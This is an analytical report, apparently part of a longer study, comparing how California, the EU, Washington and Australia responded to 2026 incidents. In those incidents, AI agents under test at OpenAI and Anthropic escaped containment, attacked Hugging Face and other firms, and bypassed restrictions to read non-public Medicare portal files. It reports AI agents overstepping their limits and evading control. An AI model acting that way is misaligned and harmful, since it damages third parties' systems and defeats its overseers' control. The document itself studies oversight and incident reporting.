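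California is considering stronger powers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that their November proposals would expand incident reporting, cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, and protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

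Officials could order an emergency shutdown only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. This would put the burden on the company to show that the system is safe enough to restart, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that the Challenger was unsafe to launch. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order.

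A shutdown power could influence companies even if officials never used it, as NHTSA's power to order recalls probably influenced Tesla. But if officials had only that power, they would have no intermediate step between reading a report and switching off a model. "Compelling evidence" is hard to obtain from a short statement, and an official who is unsure will be reluctant to close a service that millions of people use. The power to demand records or send in an expert would probably matter more often.

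The November plan partly fills this gap with independent auditors, who would test models throughout development and give the state their uncensored findings, which officials could compare with a company's report. Under two laws that Newsom signed in September, the state will register auditors and approve some of them as independent verifiers, but developers do not have to hire one (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A METR staff member told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to do so. The plan suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead.

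None of these proposals is binding. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

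## The AI intrusions of 2026: what California, Washington and Brussels did

California's November proposals followed a summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other companies' computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days in July. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three other companies. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions on 30 July.

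Several governments with very different powers heard about the same events, so their responses can be compared. The comparison is imperfect because the news became public so quickly that officials may have been reacting to press coverage.

### Who found out first

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself. It announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own tests. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, OpenAI could have told a government about the attack only a few days before it told the public.

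Outsiders also uncovered two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, months after they began.

| Incident | Who made it public | What the company told the European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI five days later | Informed officials before its own announcement, and filed a formal report |
| Three companies, disclosed in July | Anthropic | Informed officials before its announcement |
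| German website, May to July | Independent researchers, in September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | Independent researchers, in September | No formal report by 18 September |

### Brussels

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before disclosing the intrusions publicly. The Indian Express quotes one official as saying the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August, the Commission could only ask questions and rely on the companies to answer.

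The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and the Commission confirmed on 1 September that they had gone to more than 30 AI providers. The July incidents are unlikely to have been the only reason for contacting so many companies. The start date for enforcement had been in the law since 2024, and some of the requests concerned copyright. The Commission would probably have written to many of the same companies that autumn even without the incident at Hugging Face.

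The incidents may have changed what the Commission asked. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient before it sent the two companies formal requests. If that report is right, the new power to compel fuller answers mattered, because the Commission had known about the incidents since July but could not use that power until August.

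Whether OpenAI reported the incident on the German website is less clear. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the site, which is for software developers, as a message board. Four security researchers counted 14,666 changes to its pages by 3,103 agents. On 7 September, ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said OpenAI had sent an incident report and officials were examining it. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the German incident. Regnier had declined to say when the report arrived, so he may have meant the one about Hugging Face.

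There is less doubt about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations. If this account is correct, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident. Euractiv suggests that the company interpreted "serious incident" narrowly, since the attack it did report was the worst of those known.

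The Commission therefore contacted OpenAI about one incident the company had reported and one it had not. Officials evidently didn't need a formal report to ask questions, which is level 1 on the scale of official action. A report could still matter later because it commits the company to a particular account, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. The two incidents also differed in severity, so we can't infer from them what the Commission would have done about the Hugging Face attack without a report.

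The Commission may lack the legal power to act on some of these events. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts such tests out of the Commission's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test arguably became real-world testing once the agents reached another company's computers. The companies could reply that the exception for real-world testing is meant for planned trials, and that they never planned to test anything on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch think the Hugging Face attack was reportable, and OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, so the Commission has not had to settle the question. A company that wanted to resist an order to change its internal tests would have more reason to dispute the Commission's authority.

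### California

California received no report of the Hugging Face attack through its reporting channel, because SB 53 did not require one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

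Arnold and Llerena also doubted that the law applied. They thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited. KQED instead emphasised that the law excludes certain safety tests. Arnold and Llerena read that exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company.

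At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable had happened or that companies had kept quiet, and the Office had no power to find out which.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did have such a power. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He opened a formal investigation in September, about six weeks after OpenAI's announcement. He also had a personal stake in the outcome. In 2025 he had allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit company in exchange for binding security commitments, so a security failure might look partly like his own.

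In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports. Bonta then served a subpoena for information. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* dates it to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October.

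OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Bonta's questions therefore uncovered at least 50 incidents that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had revealed. Bonta has spoken of "80 known incidents", but these are losses of control that OpenAI counted itself, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not confirmed cyberattacks.

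The state could have managed the work created by a wider reporting duty. At two hours each, 80 reports would have taken one analyst about a month. But reading them would not have been enough. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of most incidents and answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

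Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first suit by a state over the attacks. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs a community. Neither claim depends on SB 53.

The fines Bonta requests look small. The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though it might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The court order he wants could matter much more. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,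 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That would be level 4 on the scale, but a judge would impose it, and only after months or years of argument.

Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order to state agencies on 18 September that covered some measures he had vetoed in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. The Office of Emergency Services had no mandatory report about Hugging Face to pass to him, so publicity is the more plausible cause. His office may also have learned something privately from OpenAI, which is based in California.

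The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include the shutdown power and wider reporting duty that legislators may now take up. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to develop more capable AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that the shutdown power is meant for when a company refuses to contain its own system. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both the vetoed bill and SB 53, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. These might have helped, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have spotted the weakness in OpenAI's tests.

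California had a lot to lose by acting. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Officials may have acted anyway for two reasons. The attorney general does not have to balance the budget, so losing that money would affect him little. Once the attacks were in the news, Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, risked blame for having vetoed the earlier bill.

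OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules might be needed but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. Crawford and Sobel's model suggests giving less weight to a request that would benefit the sender. But officials could conclude that the law needed strengthening without trusting OpenAI, because their own emergency office had said that the law did not apply.

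### Washington

It is unclear what federal officials knew before the public did. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones or when. Members of Congress later demanded records from the company "to little avail", according to Mission Local. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). A Senate inquiry can lead to hearings and subpoenas, but one senator cannot order a company to stop a test.

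The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has more direct powers. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have widened or hastened it.

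President Donald Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes as nonbinding. In October the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure, but no statute backed the demand. By mid-November members of Congress were debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

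Trump had heard many public warnings by then. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI could "kill all humans". A few days later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Scientists had warned for years that AI systems might behave unpredictably. Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", CalMatters reported, and kept arguing for speed because of competition with China.

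A thousand signatures on one letter are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent reports, because the signatories work for a handful of companies, read much of the same research and probably talked to each other before signing. But many AI employees own shares that could lose value if development slowed, which makes their warning more credible. Amodei's appeal is harder to interpret, because an agreement to slow down could protect a leading company from its rivals. When Trump called the appeals a conspiracy, he treated everyone who made them as having something to gain.

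The Hugging Face attack corroborated part of what the employees said, and because the victim had detected it, officials did not have to rely on the employees' honesty. The attack was evidence that companies could lose control of agents during a test, but not that a catastrophe was likely. An official could accept every fact about it and still oppose binding limits because he feared falling behind China. More reports of the same kind would not settle the disagreement over limits, just as more train collisions did not persuade the American railroad regulator to require automatic controls.

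In September, three state legislators, including Wiener, responded to the federal inaction by asking the companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with independent verification, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They said the pact should not replace laws.

Arnold and Llerena cite the earlier federal reaction to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as evidence that the federal government takes the lead when national security is at stake. They don't say whether a private report from Anthropic, its public announcement or the government's own tests prompted that reaction, so the case is some evidence of who is likely to act, but not of whether reporting makes them do it.

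### The companies' own pauses

The companies could stop their tests without anyone's permission. KQED reports that OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted material online, and that the company disclosed this only on 20 July. The pause is one of the few decisions of the summer that publicity cannot explain, because it came before the disclosure. OpenAI must have acted on what its own staff had found.

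The larger pauses came after the Hugging Face attack became public. On 7 August OpenAI said it had suspended some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger controls. It then stopped one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Also in August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got round its restrictions, OpenAI paused training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools. Reuters soon reported that the company had shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

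No government is known to have ordered any of these pauses. OpenAI suspended its Astra work 17 days after announcing its part in the attack. The AI Office sent a formal request for information about five weeks after the announcement, and California sued nearly four months after it. By the time the Commission began demanding documents, OpenAI was restarting its largest training run.

This comparison supports giving decision rights to whoever learns of a problem first, but an important weakness is that OpenAI held that right all along. Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it kept testing until its agents attacked another company in July. The outside investigators who examined the attack could not explain why OpenAI continued, because they had agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to assess how well the company had responded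 to what it knew. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. It may also have thought the early signs were harmless, as NASA's managers did when shuttles kept returning with damaged seals.

Pausing is also expensive for a company. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that pauses while its competitors continue has a reason to keep its pauses short, and it decides for itself when the danger has passed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause at certain warning signs. A government order would take longer, but it could apply to every company at once.

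### Reports, publicity and new powers

An official act could have followed a private report, publicity or a new legal power. At least two of the three came before the Commission's formal requests and California's lawsuit. That may also be true of some other acts, but it is unclear what companies had told those officials privately.

| Official act | Did officials have private information from a company? | Were the incidents public? | Was a new power available? |
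|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's first contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic, July | Yes | Not when the companies first informed it | No |
| Commission's formal requests, from late August | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's formal investigation, September | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Newsom's order, 18 September | Unclear | Yes | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | Unclear | Yes | No |
| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | Unclear | Reportedly not OpenAI's part when it began | No |
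| California's lawsuit, 16 November | Yes, obtained by investigators | Yes | No |

The European Commission's first contacts with the companies are the best evidence that a private report had an effect, because the companies approached it before going public. But the companies started those contacts, and officials committed to very little. The formal requests went further, but their timing is most likely explained by the date the power to send them took effect. In California, by contrast, the law that created the reporting channel did not apply, so officials relied on older laws that were not written for AI.

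Publicity came before nearly all the stronger actions, but it may not have caused them. Bonta might have sued OpenAI over a private report if he had received one in July, and the Commission might have sent the same requests even if no newspaper had covered the attack. To find out, a researcher would need to know when each office received its first private notice, what it did before the story broke, and how it treated incidents that never became public.

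California's lawsuit is a small piece of evidence that reporting incidents to governments changes what officials do. After Bonta opened an investigation, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI more than 80 times. Most of those incidents were still unknown to the public, and Bonta put the number in his complaint. He might have sued over Hugging Face anyway, but his argument that it was not an isolated failure relied partly on information that only his office had. OpenAI did not disclose that information because of a reporting law.

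## The Medicare portal incident in Australia

OpenAI reported the Australian incident itself, whereas California's attorney general had to investigate the company to learn how often it had lost control of its agents. The Australian government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal and read non-public files. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the incident to the agency on 10 September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty to report incidents.

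### From OpenAI to the prime minister's office

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates below, taken from the tabled documents.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Who could act on it then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reads non-public files | Nobody, because nobody had noticed |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI, which could tell anyone it chose |
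| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Services Australia, once somebody opened the email |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email | Services Australia, which could repair or close the portal |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking the weakness, and their chief alerts other technology executives in the agency | Services Australia |
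| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | ASD, the national cybersecurity agency, which could help to investigate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | Albanese, who could order a review or propose a law |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | Parliament and the police, as well as the government |

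The prime minister's office learned of the incident about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not record the incident for the first 54 days, then took another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Passing the news on within the government took the remaining nine. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought OpenAI's email forward by 26 days, but to shorten the first 54, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely during the test.

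Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking. He conceded it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The meeting on 1 September was an obvious chance to raise the breach. It did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach, although his security team had recorded it at least 20 days earlier. Marles is also the defence minister and ASD is in his portfolio, so a brief mention could have alerted the country's best-equipped investigators that day.

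OpenAI wrote to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI had more direct contacts in government. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that OpenAI staff sent a draft press release directly to officials in December 2025.

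Even a daily check should have found the email within 24 hours, but it went unread for more than 35. Staff began testing the claim on Monday, after the weekend, although the agency's security centre works round the clock. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said the usual time between someone discovering a weakness and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If so, an attacker could have used the same weakness before anyone at the agency had read about it.

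OpenAI's email reported that its model had entered the portal and warned that the portal had a weakness someone else might exploit. Services Australia's staff concentrated on the weakness. Their chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and the matter went to ASD once testers had confirmed the weakness.

Officials were sensible to run tests before repairing the portal, but they had less reason to wait before telling ministers. A company has little to gain by falsely admitting that its own product broke into a government computer, so the admission was credible if it really came from OpenAI, which officials could have confirmed by telephone. OpenAI offered a briefing in its first email, but Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department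 website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials. A later account, Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Because that account is third-hand, it doesn't show that the email was wrong, but it is a reason to treat the email as OpenAI's first assessment, which needed checking.

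The government already knew the agency had weaknesses. The national auditor, ANAO, had found Services Australia's management of cybersecurity incidents only "partly effective". In May 2026 the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned every federal agency that frontier AI was creating a "vulnerability storm". Neither warning was about this portal or this inbox, and the agency may have improved since the audit. But these general warnings had not been enough to get somebody to read an important email promptly.

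### What the law required, and why the police did not investigate

No known Australian law required OpenAI to send the email. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that such notices were at their discretion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires ransomware payments to be reported within 72 hours (Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*), but nobody had demanded a ransom.

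Services Australia needed no special power to protect its own portal, and it eventually closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The government set up the AI Safety Institute with only an advisory role, although the institute might have seemed the natural place to report a misbehaving AI model. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes it as having no statutory powers.

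Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions. Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Albanese said the government would consider referring it to the police (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The statement appears in Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled from press reports. By then the prime minister had described the breach on television and OpenAI had apologised for it, so the police almost certainly knew about it. They were waiting for a formal report, which Services Australia, as the victim, could presumably have filed.

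A formal report might not have led to charges. Burke said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded", which suggests that officials saw it as difficult to prosecute a company for something it did not know its agent was doing. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question.

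### The rapid review and what the government has promised

On 24 September Albanese announced a review of how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI. His department led the review, with help from ASD, the AI Safety Institute and other bodies, including Services Australia, the agency that had left the email unread.

The review made 18 recommendations, and on 10 November Albanese said the government had accepted all of them and begun to carry them out. His department published the recommendations, but the government has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders cannot check that judgement or know what the reviewers thought of the delay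 at Services Australia.

Some recommendations deal with the government's own conduct. Agencies will get clearer rules on when to pass a report upwards, and will have to shut down or isolate systems that do not need an internet connection. Ministers can order most of these changes without a new law, and the changes address the nine days that the news stayed inside the government.

The obligations on companies are less settled. The published recommendation is for agencies to "consider options to reform the criminal law to improve AI safety". One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Accepting the recommendation commits the government only to considering such reforms. The review also asked the government to consider a mandatory reporting scheme, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting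 of AI incidents*. Albanese went further in public and said that companies would have to report.

He also said the new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that broke the rules. The government plans to put the safety requirements and the regulator's powers into a bill in 2027. It has not said how quickly companies would have to report incidents. Until parliament passes the bill, OpenAI has no more duty to report them than it had in August.

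Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises a more detailed proposal from the final report of a parliamentary committee that had been studying AI. Under this proposal, regulators could not penalise a company based on what it was required to disclose, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This would reduce the risk a company takes by reporting honestly on itself, which Cruise's fines did little to do. It could also lead to disputes about whether an investigator would have found the same evidence without the report.

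The government asked OpenAI questions (level 1 on the scale of official action) and opened an investigation (level 2). It protected its own system but did not issue OpenAI a binding order, and the rule change (level 5) is still only planned.

### One email, or a government already preparing to act

The email changed what Services Australia did. Staff were repairing and strengthening their systems by 14 September, ten days before the public heard about the incident, so publicity cannot explain that work. Kwon agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written. The agency could confirm the weakness, had the authority to fix it and had little to lose by doing so.

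The case that the email changed national policy is weaker. A Senate committee had recommended an AI law in 2024 (TechRepublic, *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). The government decided against one in its national AI plan of late 2025, and it still described existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI's risks in its reply to the committee (Australian Government, 2026). By 15 July, however, Albanese had announced an Office for AI and mandatory national standards, with legislation to follow in 2027 (Advoc8, *Mandatory AI Standards, and Victoria gets a new Premier*). In August he and the state leaders agreed that parliament would legislate early the next year (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, transcript).

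Officials heard about the breach in September, after the decision to legislate, so it cannot have caused that decision. It did not obviously speed up the law either, since the bill is still due in 2027.

The incident may have changed what goes into the bill. Advoc8's summary of the July plan mentions data centres, energy, water, copyright and investment, but not incident reporting or a safety regulator. The November plan includes both, and several of its parts match problems in the incident: OpenAI was slow to report it, Services Australia was slow to pass the news on, and nobody was sure whether a crime had occurred. But Australian officials could also have copied a reporting duty from California or the European Union, and the attack on Hugging Face had given them a reason to in July.

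The July plan probably made the email more influential. The government was already drafting an AI law, so it could add a reporting duty without first deciding whether to have a law at all, just as the American cities only had to reword a letter they already sent. If the same email had arrived in 2025, it might have led only to a repaired portal.

The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of the report. Albanese announced the breach only five days after the prime minister's office learned of it, which is too short a time to show what he would have done if it had stayed private. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so they had publicity in mind even in private discussions. The breach then dominated the headlines in a country that treasures Medicare, although Albanese called its direct implications minor.

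He also had political reasons to be firm. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). But acting was risky, because the government wanted investment from American AI companies and its earlier technology laws had angered the Trump administration. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told Reuters that ministers seemed either not to expect an American backlash or to have decided that public concern at home favoured action (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)).

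Even OpenAI, like Anthropic, told parliament that it would welcome the main proposal, a duty to report incidents. Ministers could therefore promise one without the two companies opposing the principle. The companies may resist more when the bill sets a deadline and penalties.

Drafts of the national standards from August would help show how much effect the email had. If they already contained a duty to report incidents, the breach mainly gave Albanese an occasion to announce it. If the duty was first added after 19 September, the email or the publicity that followed was probably the reason.
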